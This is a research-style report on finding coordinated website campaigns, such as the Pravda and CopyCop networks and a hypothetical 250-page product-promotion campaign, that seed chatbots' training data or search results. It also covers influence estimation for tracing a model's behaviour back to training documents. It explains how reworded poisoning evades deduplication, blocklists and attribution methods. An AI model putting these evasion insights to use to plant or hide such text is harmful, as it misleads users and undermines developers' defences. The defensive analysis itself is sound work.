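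Counting many weak ties should suit websites, because a site contains so much besides the campaign's page. Suppose that 60 of the heater sites link to one shop, and that only 80 of the 33.1 million domains in the August 2026 crawl do. The link's weight is ln(33,100,000/80), or 12.9. If each site also links to 50 other domains with a weight of 5 each, and two sites have none of those in common, their similarity is:

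12.9² / (12.9² + 50 × 5²) ≈ 0.12

A filter that keeps only strong ties would probably discard this one. But each of the 60 sites would have 59 such ties, which a centrality score could detect. The score would also flag 60 honest shops that all credit the same web designer in their footers.

How a detector combines its signals also matters. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) combined four signals (variety of vocabulary, bursts of posting, shared phrases and similarity of meaning) into one score for Telegram channels and Reddit communities. The pro-Russian channel Rybar ranked first for similarity of meaning but last overall, because it writes mostly in Russian and shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels. They conclude that no single signal is enough. They had no list of channels known to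 be coordinated, so we can't tell whether Rybar's low rank was a mistake. But such a score could easily miss a reworded campaign, whose pages agree in meaning but share little wording. Accepting a tie based on any one trait, as Luceri and colleagues did, avoids this problem but lets in more innocent ties.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe et al., 2026) reports that checking every post with a large language model is often too slow and expensive, so platforms typically use these models only for cases that smaller ones can't settle. A corpus builder could similarly use comparisons that need little compute to find candidate groups of documents, then have a language model read a sample from each group.

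### What platforms report

Platforms publish more about what they removed than about how they found it. Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook's 2019 definition covers sets of accounts, pages or groups that work together to mislead people, with fake accounts central to the operation. The claims they promote don't have to be false. Twitter (now X) published archives of posts from accounts it linked to governments. Google and TikTok report "influence operations", while Reddit uses the broader term "content manipulation", which includes spam and rigged voting.

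Platforms don't always agree on what breaks their rules. Google and Twitter removed parts of Spamouflage, a propaganda campaign against Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement. Reddit considered the campaign's posts one-sided and low-quality, but did not treat them as a violation.

Some of the most useful evidence is no longer public, because Twitter has stopped showing which app posted each tweet and has withdrawn its archive of removed campaigns. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) studied the app names in 43 of these campaigns. One app appeared in campaigns linked to ten countries. The researchers think that it and dozens of similarly named apps belonged to a service that different clients rented, but they could not confirm this because the apps are gone. Adding app use to a detector improved it modestly but consistently.

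### Why takedowns are a biased test

Researchers often test detectors by checking whether they flag the accounts in Twitter's archive of removed accounts. These tests also need ordinary accounts. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) provides 303,000 of them for 26 campaigns, selected because they used a campaign's hashtags on the same dates.

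The archive contains only campaigns that Twitter caught and omits any that left none of the traces Twitter looked for, so recall on the archive is probably higher than recall on all campaigns. Luceri and colleagues point out that Twitter never explained exactly how it identified the accounts, so nobody outside the company can correct for this bias.

Measured precision may instead be too low. Seckin and colleagues give the example of a campaign account that used the hashtag #crypto. The ordinary accounts matched to it might include a spammer's network promoting a cryptocurrency. A detector that found this network would be right, but the test would count every account in it as a false alarm.

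The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to coordination. The archive holds a campaign account's entire history, sometimes spanning years, and may include posts from before someone hijacked the account. An ordinary account's record stops at 100 posts and often covers a short period. A program trained on this data could learn to recognise long records. Luceri and colleagues trained a classifier whose alarms were correct 96% of the time, and some of that success may come from differences like these.

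Studies without ground truth face the more basic problem of deciding how much similarity indicates coordination. Mannocci and colleagues reviewed 125 papers and found that researchers usually choose their thresholds arbitrarily, with the time within which two actions count as simultaneous ranging from one second to 11 days. They also say the field lacks well-defined null models.

Keeping a fixed percentage of ties, such as the top 1%, doesn't solve this, because a dataset with 100,000 ties and no coordination would still have 1,000 left. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, used labels of this kind for tweets about the 2019 British election. They call the accounts coordinated rather than inauthentic because the data can't show whether the accounts were genuine.

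### When activists and fans coordinate

A common criticism of this research is that people coordinate online for good reasons. Activists agree on a hashtag, fans of a singer all post on the day an album comes out, and customers organise a boycott. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok reserved large numbers of tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and stayed away, leaving rows of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers had not used fake accounts or tried to mislead Facebook's users.

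The platforms' main reply to the criticism is that their rules prohibit deception and allow coordination on its own. But a rule against deception doesn't cover real people who organise harassment under their own names. In 2021 Facebook added a category for networks of mostly authentic users who systematically break its rules to cause harm. People may also have good reasons to hide their identities. Mannocci and colleagues mention protesters in the Arab Spring, who did so to avoid government reprisals.

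Researchers tend to treat finding a coordinated group and judging it as separate tasks. Pacheco and colleagues say their method doesn't reveal a group's intent or whether its members are genuine, and they recommend inspecting every suspicious group by hand. When they studied posts about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in Syria, the method found one group of accounts attacking the organisation and another defending it. Separating the tasks is reasonable for researchers, who can stop at describing a group, but a developer has to decide whether to train on its text.

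Timing can help detect coordination on social media. Mannocci and colleagues report that members of deceptive or harmful groups tend to act within minutes of each other, while spontaneous groups are more loosely synchronised. AI-run campaigns might still leave this kind of trace. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 AI-controlled accounts, ten of which were told to promote a political candidate. Telling the ten which accounts were on their side was enough to make them repost the same material and write similar messages. The effect was nearly as strong as when they met regularly to vote on a strategy. But nobody had asked them to hide their coordination, and separate websites have little reason to repost each other's material.

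For the heater campaign, the closest equivalent to a fake account is a site that hides who runs it. A marketing firm deceives readers if it runs 200 blogs and presents them as the work of unrelated families. Satisfied customers who praise Brand A on their own blogs are just fans. A defender would need evidence of who owns the sites to tell the two cases apart.

### Tracking stories across 4,076 news sites

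The largest published system for finding shared stories on the open web comes from Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*. They started from 4,076 news sites that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check had mostly already assessed. About half counted as reliable, a quarter as mixed and a quarter as unreliable. The system works as follows:

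1. Visit every site daily and save its articles. From January 2022 to July 2023 this produced 29 million articles.
2. Split the articles into passages of at most 100 words, because one article often deals with several things. This gave 428 million passages.
3. Compute an embedding of each passage with e5-base-v2, a public model that the team tuned on news text.
4. Group the embeddings with an algorithm called DP-Means. It resembles the k-means step in SemDeDup, but nobody has to fix the number of clusters in advance. A passage that isn't similar enough to any existing cluster starts a new one.
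5. Discard every cluster in which one site supplied at least half the passages. This removes authors' biographies and other text that a site repeats on its own pages.

The result was 146,212 clusters, each meant to be one story, a set of texts about the same event or issue. The team chose the similarity threshold using pairs of news articles that people had graded for whether they covered the same story. The F1 score peaked at 0.793, near a cosine similarity of 0.50.

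The system grew out of a smaller one, described in *Specious Sites* (Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric, 2023), which tracked 1,334 unreliable sites through most of 2022. The smaller system used a different embedding model, grouped 25.3 million passages at a threshold of 0.60, and found 52,036 narratives. Two experts judged a sample of passage pairs, and about 96% of the pairs at that threshold shared a narrative.

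Both teams also checked 30 finished clusters by hand. In the 2025 system, 99.3% of the passages belonged in their assigned clusters, compared with 98.9% in the earlier one. These high figures measure only precision. If the algorithm had split one story across ten clusters, each cluster could still look perfect. Neither check would reveal this kind of splitting, which is the more likely failure for a reworded campaign.

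The fifth step helps find campaigns because it keeps only text that appears on several sites. It would still keep many templates and syndicated columns.

### What it would cost on a whole corpus

Grouping the 428 million passages took the equivalent of 12 days on one A100, a processor widely used for AI. Olmo 3's web pool would yield at least 61 billion passages of this length, about 140 times as many. If the time grew in proportion, the job would take roughly a week on 256 A100s.

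It could take much longer, because the algorithm compares each passage with the existing clusters, and a bigger corpus has more clusters. If the number of clusters also rose 140-fold, the same 256 processors would need more than two and a half years. But the 2025 system took only eight times as long as the 2023 one to process 17 times as many passages, though on different hardware. A developer would probably have to divide the corpus by subject first or use a faster approximate search.

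### Which side each site takes

Hanley and colleagues also had to handle clusters that mix opposing opinions, because reliable and unreliable sites mostly cover the same events. Articles from both kinds of site appeared in 62.5% of their clusters. They therefore added stance detection, which uses a classifier to label a passage as for, against or neutral towards a named person or thing.

The system picks out the most distinctive nouns in each cluster and has the classifier judge every passage against them. The 96.3 million judgements took another 15 days of A100 time. On two standard test sets, the classifier had F1 scores of 0.78 for subjects that were new to it and 0.85 for news text. These results are good evidence that a defender can sort passages by opinion as well as by subject, even in a large collection.

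The team judged stances only on the 5,000 most frequent names and nouns, such as Ukraine, vaccines and Pfizer. A brand of portable heater would be unlikely to make that list. To cover such brands, a defender would have to add many less common names, and most of the extra work would go into checking brands that nobody is promoting covertly.

Stance is also better evidence of a site's opinions than of coordination. A simple classifier using only stances could separate unreliable sites from the rest with 85.9% accuracy. Unreliable sites were more often against vaccines and against Ukraine, and they leaned further to the right. A developer who filtered a corpus by stance would mostly remove political views, whether or not the sites expressing them were connected.

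### Who copies whom

The system finds connections between sites with an algorithm called NETINF. It takes the dates on which each site covered each story and looks for the network of influences that best explains the order. If one site repeatedly covers stories shortly after another, the algorithm infers that the later site copies the earlier one.

The inference relies on the strong assumption that every site got each story from exactly one other site. Two newsrooms that report on the same fire independently can therefore look like a source and a copier. A site can also appear to spread claims that it is rebutting. When the team mapped the spread of anti-vaccine stories, the reliable site that seemed most influenced was Science-Based Medicine, which often quotes anti-vaccine claims in its reporting.

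Even so, the method found a real network. The team ran it on about 40,000 stories, mostly from unreliable and mixed sites, then grouped the sites by their inferred links. One group consisted of 338 sites that presented themselves as local news under harmless names such as southindynews.com and northalaskanews.com. Domain registration records showed that all had used the same registrar, and further investigation led to a single owner, Metric Media LLC. The company publishes software-generated text and promotes right-wing views.

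This is the closest real case to the 200 heater sites, since hundreds of sites that looked separate had one owner. But these sites would be easier to detect. They largely repeated the same text, so MinHash would probably have linked many of them. They were also all on the list of sites to watch, whereas the heater pages could be anywhere on the web.

The grouping alone did not show that anything was wrong, because other groups included 885 fairly mainstream news and tabloid sites, 492 local outlets and 334 international ones that had simply covered the same subjects. Ownership set the 338 sites apart, and the researchers had to look that up outside the articles.

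### From platform signals to crawl data

A corpus builder using Common Crawl's monthly releases would have less precise dates than Hanley and colleagues did, and could work out only a rough order of events. In their study, a site picked up a story an average of 38.4 days after the site it seemed to copy, and the differences between reliable and unreliable sites were mostly a matter of days. The 2023 team also searched Common Crawl for articles that their daily visits had missed, and Hanley and colleagues report that these made up less than 1% of the total. This suggests that the daily visits missed few articles, but it doesn't show how many Common Crawl missed.

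Ownership may be easier to trace than timing. Many sites use outside services to count visitors or show advertisements, and the code of each page often contains the customer's account number. Two sites with the same number probably have the same owner or manager. A defender would have to collect these numbers from the raw pages. Agencies that run websites for many clients would cause false alarms, and giving more weight to rarer numbers would only partly reduce them.

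The table lists the main signals that platforms and researchers use and what could replace them in a crawl:

| Signal on a platform | Nearest equivalent in crawl data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Domain, or the name on a comment | One owner can have many domains, and two people can use the same name |
| Date when someone opened the account | First crawl that includes the domain | A site may be years older; registration records are better but aren't part of the crawl |
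| Posting time | First snapshot in which the text appears | Accurate to about a month at best |
| Shared links | Outgoing links, weighted by rarity | Honest reviewers also link to the shop |
| Shared text | MinHash groups and clusters of passage embeddings | Embeddings mostly capture the subject |
| Shared hashtags | Unusual phrases or product names | A popular product has many honest mentions |
| Posting app | Page template, publishing software and tracker account numbers | Thousands of unrelated sites can use one template |
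| Change of username | Sudden change of a domain's subject or owner | People buy and sell domains for ordinary reasons |
| Followers | Links from one site to another | Most links say little about who works together |
| Login addresses, devices and phone numbers | None | A server's IP address shows only where the site's files are, and many sites can share one |
| Likes, views and private messages | None | – |
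| Asking a suspicious user to prove their identity | None | A developer could write to a site's owner, but the owner has no duty to answer |

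## Reports of real campaigns that may have reached AI systems

Investigators have used several of these signals to expose networks of websites whose text may have reached chatbots. The text could reach a chatbot if a developer trains a model on the pages, or if the chatbot finds them through a live web search while answering a question. Most of the published evidence concerns web search, which does not involve a pretraining corpus.

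### The Pravda network

The best-known case is a group of pro-Russian news sites called the Pravda network. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, first described it. The investigators began with one site aimed at France, pravda-fr.com. Four sites aimed at other Western countries shared its server address, page code, layout and outgoing links. The investigators also found 41 sites named after Ukrainian towns, all with the string "ZOV" in their code, and tied them to the first five through a shared icon and neighbouring server addresses. They then used server addresses to find another 147 sites, for a total of 193.

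The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) has since confirmed who runs the sites. According to its report *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), archived copies of the earliest sites displayed the logo of TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in 2025, but DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that the sites still pass on material from sanctioned Russian outlets.

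The network only republishes Telegram posts, news agency stories and official announcements, many of them machine-translated. One French article translated the surname of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as the French word for "column". The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months but averaged only about 31,000 visits each in November 2023.

American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) estimates that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. The researchers counted the articles published on ten of its 97 sites over 48 hours and scaled up. The estimate is rough because one of the ten sites supplied over half the articles. The network's US-focused site, which was not in the sample, published more in 48 hours than all ten sampled sites combined. Axios' *Russian disinformation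 floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counted 150 sites in the network.

A corpus builder could remove most of this material with existing methods. The American Sunlight Project often found the same English article on several of the sites, so deduplication would catch many of the copies. By 2025 most of the sites were subdomains of news-pravda.com, so blocking that domain would exclude them. MinHash would miss the translations, which are semantic duplicates, but they are on the same domain.

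### How much of it reached a crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) appears to give the only published count of Pravda pages in Common Crawl. For the main English-language site, the number of archived pages rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. In early 2025, the site for the United States alone was publishing that many articles about every 23 days, which suggests that the crawler has saved only a small part of the network's output.

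The count covers what the crawler saved from one site, before any filtering or deduplication. Nobody seems to have published a count for the sites in other languages, or for any Pravda site in a finished training corpus.

DFRLab also checked whether a model had memorised propaganda from other sources. The researchers gave Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article and let it continue the text. It reproduced an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model did not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab could not test most Pravda articles this way, because the model's training data ends in December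 2023.

A site's design also affects whether crawlers capture its text. Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms, loads its articles with scripts that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archived copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Press releases on the same domains needed no scripts, and the model could reproduce some of them.

DFRLab concludes that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but the evidence doesn't support that much confidence. A model that can reproduce an article may not repeat its claims when answering questions, and no published experiment has trained a model on Pravda pages to test whether it would.

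In the closest experiment, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a 13-billion-parameter model additional pretraining on articles from Chinese state media. After 6,400 articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons when asked in Chinese. This is good evidence that ordinary propaganda with no trigger can change a base model. But the articles were concentrated at the end of training, whereas in a web crawl they would be scattered among billions of other pages.

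The same team measured how much of this material is in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, and described the method on a companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* They compared each document's five-word sequences with those in two collections of known state articles, and counted a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.2. In total, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned major Communist Party meetings, the share reached 24%. The search worked because the researchers already had the originals and many sites reprint them closely, but it would find few articles that had been freely reworded.

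### CopyCop and its rewritten news

CopyCop is closer to a reworded campaign, because its operators use language models to rewrite other people's articles. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), by the security company Recorded Future, describes 12 websites posing as American, British and French news outlets. The company started from two sites that researchers at Clemson University had already linked, and found the others through a shared visitor-tracking server and reused security certificates, the files that let a browser set up an encrypted connection. The sites also shared page templates and fictitious journalists, and most posted new articles automatically every hour.

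The operators had also made mistakes. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the instruction to rewrite the text from a conservative standpoint, against President Macron's "liberal policies". Some image files had Russian names that matched headlines on a Russian news site.

*Generative propaganda* (2025), a study led by Morgan Wack of Clemson University, compared articles from DCWeekly, one of the two original sites, before and after it began using AI. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that the study covered nearly 23,000 articles and that the site's output doubled. The range of subjects also changed, and readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. A before-and-after comparison of one site can't rule out other causes, such as more staff or money. The survey measured the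 effect on people, so it doesn't show what the articles would do to a model.

The network has grown quickly since. Recorded Future (2024) found 120 more sites, with over 1,000 invented author profiles. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports more than 300 further sites set up in 2025. It attributes them to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence. The operators now appear to run their own versions of Meta's Llama 3, modified not to refuse requests.

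Icard, Vuichard and colleagues measured how varied the rewritten text is in *Propaganda Forensics*. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the CopyCop sites and compared them with mainstream French news from the same year. After they removed duplicates, nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the mainstream ones. A search for articles that share more than half their sentences would therefore miss about nine in ten CopyCop articles.

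The team also used a language model to look for leftover instructions and remarks. One article contained the rewriting model's ten-point checklist of completed steps, including changing the wording, removing references to other media, condemning the French and Ukrainian presidents and praising Putin. The published counts add up to 238 articles with some kind of leak, or 9% of the total, spread over 50 of the 84 sites. Filtering pages one at a time for these leaks would remove at most about 9% of the articles, while a defender who grouped pages by site would have a reason to examine 60% of the sites. Some of the leaks are weak evidence, such as stray English phrases inviting readers to subscribe, which an honest French blog might also have.

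The heater campaign would repeat one claim in 250 wordings, whereas CopyCop mostly retells many different news stories with the same slant. Embeddings would probably place each rewritten article beside honest reports of the same event, so CopyCop's articles might never form a cluster of their own. Of 35 American CopyCop sites that Recorded Future studied, 29 had so far published only rewritten news from elsewhere and no planted stories, which helps a site look genuine until the operators need it.

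Nobody seems to have counted the CopyCop pages in Common Crawl or an open training corpus either. Counting them would be fairly easy, because Recorded Future publishes lists of the domains and Icard and colleagues have released their articles. A developer could also use those pages to test realistically whether a detector groups the sites without seeing the list.

### Groups that poison crawlers openly

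Some site owners openly feed bad text to AI crawlers, using the Nepenthes tool or the Poison Fountain service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found pages from both in Common Crawl, a source of training data, but did not show that any model had changed as a result.

These projects aim to damage models in general, so their pages needn't agree on any claim, and a search for suspicious agreement could miss them. But a defender can collect samples from a publicly advertised tool and search a corpus for similar text. Poison Fountain is probably the harder of the two to block by address, because it is a service that can supply text to otherwise unrelated sites.

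### Deliberate steering or thin coverage

The American Sunlight Project introduced the term "LLM grooming" for spreading text so that language models absorb it. Its case that Pravda does this is circumstantial. Pravda's sites are awkward for people to use, with no search function and unreliable scrolling, but they publish in bulk and are designed to attract search engines. The project also considers two other motives, which could apply at the same time: filling the web with pro-Russian material so that people come across it, and making claims seem true by repeating them in different places.

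Dougan has been more explicit about his own aims. The Decoder quotes him telling a conference that the more diverse the information is, "the more it influences the training and the future AI". This is direct evidence that someone involved in such campaigns wants to influence AI training and sees variety as an advantage. However, investigators link Dougan to CopyCop, and they link Pravda to a different operator, TigerWeb, so his words don't establish why Pravda exists.

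In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots, tested on 15 false stories that Pravda had spread, repeated the stories in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticise the test for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers as repeating a story when they had flagged the claim as disinformation.

The researchers also ran their own test with 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. They asked four chatbots each question four times in each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All the Pravda citations came from NewsGuard's questions or the ones based on obscure stories. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of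 "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared for all three kinds of question.

That last step is doubtful. Planted text should have the most effect where little else competes with it, whether or not its writers chose the subject for that reason, so thin coverage could be what lets a deliberate campaign succeed. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they consider it unlikely for Pravda, which copies pro-Kremlin material regardless of how well other media cover the subject. This is a reasonable argument about Pravda's intentions, but a network that publishes this indiscriminately will still fill some gaps by accident.

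The study also provides little evidence about training. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. The other 17 could reflect training data, other websites or invention, and the test can't distinguish among these.

Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested such gaps. The researchers chose claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly anywhere else, such as the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71% of another 128. Many of these answers included a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers on contested claims), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

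The researchers then blocked 191 known sites from Claude's search. Without the blocklist, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it, for one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but the claims had probably spread to sites not on the list. A corpus builder who relies on a blocklist could have the same problem.

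The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), points to a third explanation. The study, from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during that year's Latvian election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of the citations to such sources, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions.

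Assistants cited these sources most often on well-documented subjects, which doesn't fit the idea that they do so only when nothing else is available. The researchers mainly attribute the citations to how assistants choose sources in each language. They point out that citations of hostile sources did not increase before the election, although coordinated interference might be expected to cause an increase. This is weak evidence against interference by a network like Pravda, which publishes all year round. Pravda's small share of citations is stronger evidence that the covert network adds little to what open state media already achieve.

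The audits give very different percentages partly because they count different things. The table includes one by the think tank ISD, which asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages:

| Audit | Subject of the questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False stories spread by Pravda | Repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | False claims, many of them obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
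| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | almost 20% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

The assistants could search the web as they answered, so a citation shows what the search returned, and none of these figures measures poisoned training data. To test for an effect of training, researchers would have to switch off web search and compare models trained with and without the network's pages.

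### Which signs a corpus keeps

Most of the evidence that exposed Pravda and CopyCop would be missing from a finished corpus:

| Sign | Network | In the raw crawl records? | In the corpus text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared server address | Both | Yes, unless a protection service hides it | No |
| Registration dates or email addresses | Both | No | No |
| Reused security certificates | CopyCop | No | No |
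| Same template, code strings or tracking server | Both | Yes | No |
| New articles every hour | CopyCop | Only if the page gives a time | Rarely |
| Articles copied from known sources | Both | Yes | Yes, until deduplication |
| Leftover instructions and chatbot remarks | CopyCop | Yes | Yes, unless a model rewrites the page |
| Promotion by known propaganda accounts | CopyCop | No | No |

Even the raw records would not have shown where most of the 35 American CopyCop sites were hosted. Those sites used Cloudflare, which relays traffic between a site and its visitors, so a crawler would have recorded Cloudflare's address. Recorded Future had to use other data to trace them to a single server. The signs that remain in the text, copied articles and leftover instructions, are there because operators saved effort or didn't check their output.

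VIGINUM also had one site to start from, and Recorded Future had two. Their reports show that a defender can uncover a whole network from a single suspicious site. A corpus builder has no such starting point, and the reports don't explain how to find one among 33 million domains.

Known campaigns are a biased sample, as social media takedowns are, because they include only what someone detected. Pravda and CopyCop were large and political, reused the same infrastructure, and operated where governments and researchers were already looking for Russian propaganda. A campaign of 250 pages on separately run sites would leave far fewer of these traces, and if it covertly praised portable heaters, no public agency would be investigating it. The audits count only citations to sites already on a list, so they would also miss an undiscovered network, however often chatbots cited it.

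## Attempts to trace a model's behaviour back to its training documents

Once a model has been trained, its behaviour can narrow the search for poisoned documents. If a chatbot recommends Brand A heaters more often than the evidence warrants, its developer can search the corpus for the documents that taught it to do so, instead of looking for suspicious agreement on millions of subjects at once.

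Someone has to notice the preference before it can be traced. This is harder than noticing that a model produces gibberish after a trigger, because a model that favours a particular heater looks normal. A developer could prompt each new model to compare thousands of pairs of brands, then check for large changes from the previous model's answers. Many of those changes would have innocent causes, such as a redesigned product.

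### What influence estimation asks

Influence estimation predicts how a model's answer would change if the developer retrained it without a given document. Testing this by retraining is infeasible for billions of documents and takes a lot of compute even for a few. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check on 50 examples from a training set of 1,024 short texts. Chance affects every run, so the team repeated the whole comparison with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

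Researchers therefore estimate the change from the trained model:

change in loss on the answer ≈ (1/N) × g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here q is the answer to trace, such as "Brand A" in reply to "Which heater is safer?", and d is one of the N documents in the corpus. g(q) and g(d) are the gradients of the loss on q and on d, each with one number per parameter. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the model's current parameters, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

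The formula is easiest to read from right to left. g(d) gives the direction in which the document pulled the parameters. H⁻¹ converts this pull into a shift, which is larger for parameters that the rest of the corpus constrains only loosely. Multiplying by g(q) gives the effect of that shift on the answer. A positive result means that the model would predict the answer less well without the document.

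Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. The Hessian is also far too big to compute, since it would have 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters.

### Finding the documents that state a fact

The first method to cover a whole pretraining corpus for a model of that size was TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. It makes the formula manageable in four steps:

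1. Calculate the gradient for each passage, and divide each number in it by that parameter's typical gradient size, so that a few extreme parameters don't dominate.
2. Compress the gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients.
3. Replace the Hessian with an estimate based on the compressed gradients. This estimate also plays down whatever all the test questions have in common, such as their phrasing.
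4. Scale every result to length 1, so that the influence score becomes a cosine similarity.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, which they had split into 365 million passages, and traced 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in. They compared TrackStar with a search by embeddings and with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words:

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after one more training step on a retrieved passage |
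|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Ordinary search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. Many of TrackStar's passages seem to work by making an answer more likely in general. When the model wrongly answered "English" to a question about the language of the work *Présent*, one of the top passages was a web page with repeated notices that an entry was only available in English. For the heater campaign, pages that mention Brand A constantly might therefore outrank pages that argue for it.

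Sindlinger and colleagues checked more carefully whether the highest-scoring texts are the ones a model learned from. They trained small models with and without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and kept only the facts that a model learned with those sentences but not without them. Even then, sentences mentioning both parts made up at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences. In one model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one part. The models had at most a few hundred million parameters, and Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues found that influential passages and fact-stating passages overlap more as models improve. But in earlier work cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, supporting documents reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

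The form of a text can also distort the scores. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, put the same questions into several answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data. Gradients for different subjects in the same type of format had a similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while those for the same questions in different types of format had a similarity of about zero. These were short fine-tuning examples, so the effect may be weaker for web pages, but a question about heaters could still match the campaign's forum answer better than its parenting story only because the forum answer is also a reply to a question.

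### Exact matches and ordinary search

A much faster approach searches the corpus for the model's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace for the Allen Institute's open models. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in about 4.5 seconds per answer, using a suffix array, the sorted index that some pipelines use to remove repeated passages. For each position in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual runs, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents with BM25.

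This would work well for a backdoor with a fixed output, such as the harmful command in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Rewording defeats it, because a model that has learned the heater claim from 250 different wordings will probably state it in yet another, and any long match could just as easily come from an honest page. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar failure with code. After the researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace's ranking score for passages of more than 15 tokens was about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method's. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that a match is not evidence that a document caused the output.

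Semantic search handles rewording better. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that embeds a user's prompt and retrieves the nearest documents from Dolma, an open training corpus. A developer could search for the heater claim in the same way. The results would include honest reviews and wouldn't show which pages affected the model. But the search would narrow billions of pages to perhaps a few thousand, and the developer could then compare their links and hosting. Given the results for TrackStar, this is probably the better first step when the pages state the claim openly.

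### Influence spread over 250 pages

Influence estimation has difficulty with reworded campaigns because it estimates how a model would change if one document were removed. Removing one heater page would leave the other 249 in place. Suppose the whole campaign raises the chance that a model recommends Brand A from 50% to 60%. Removing a single page would then lower that chance by about 0.04 percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from random differences between training runs.

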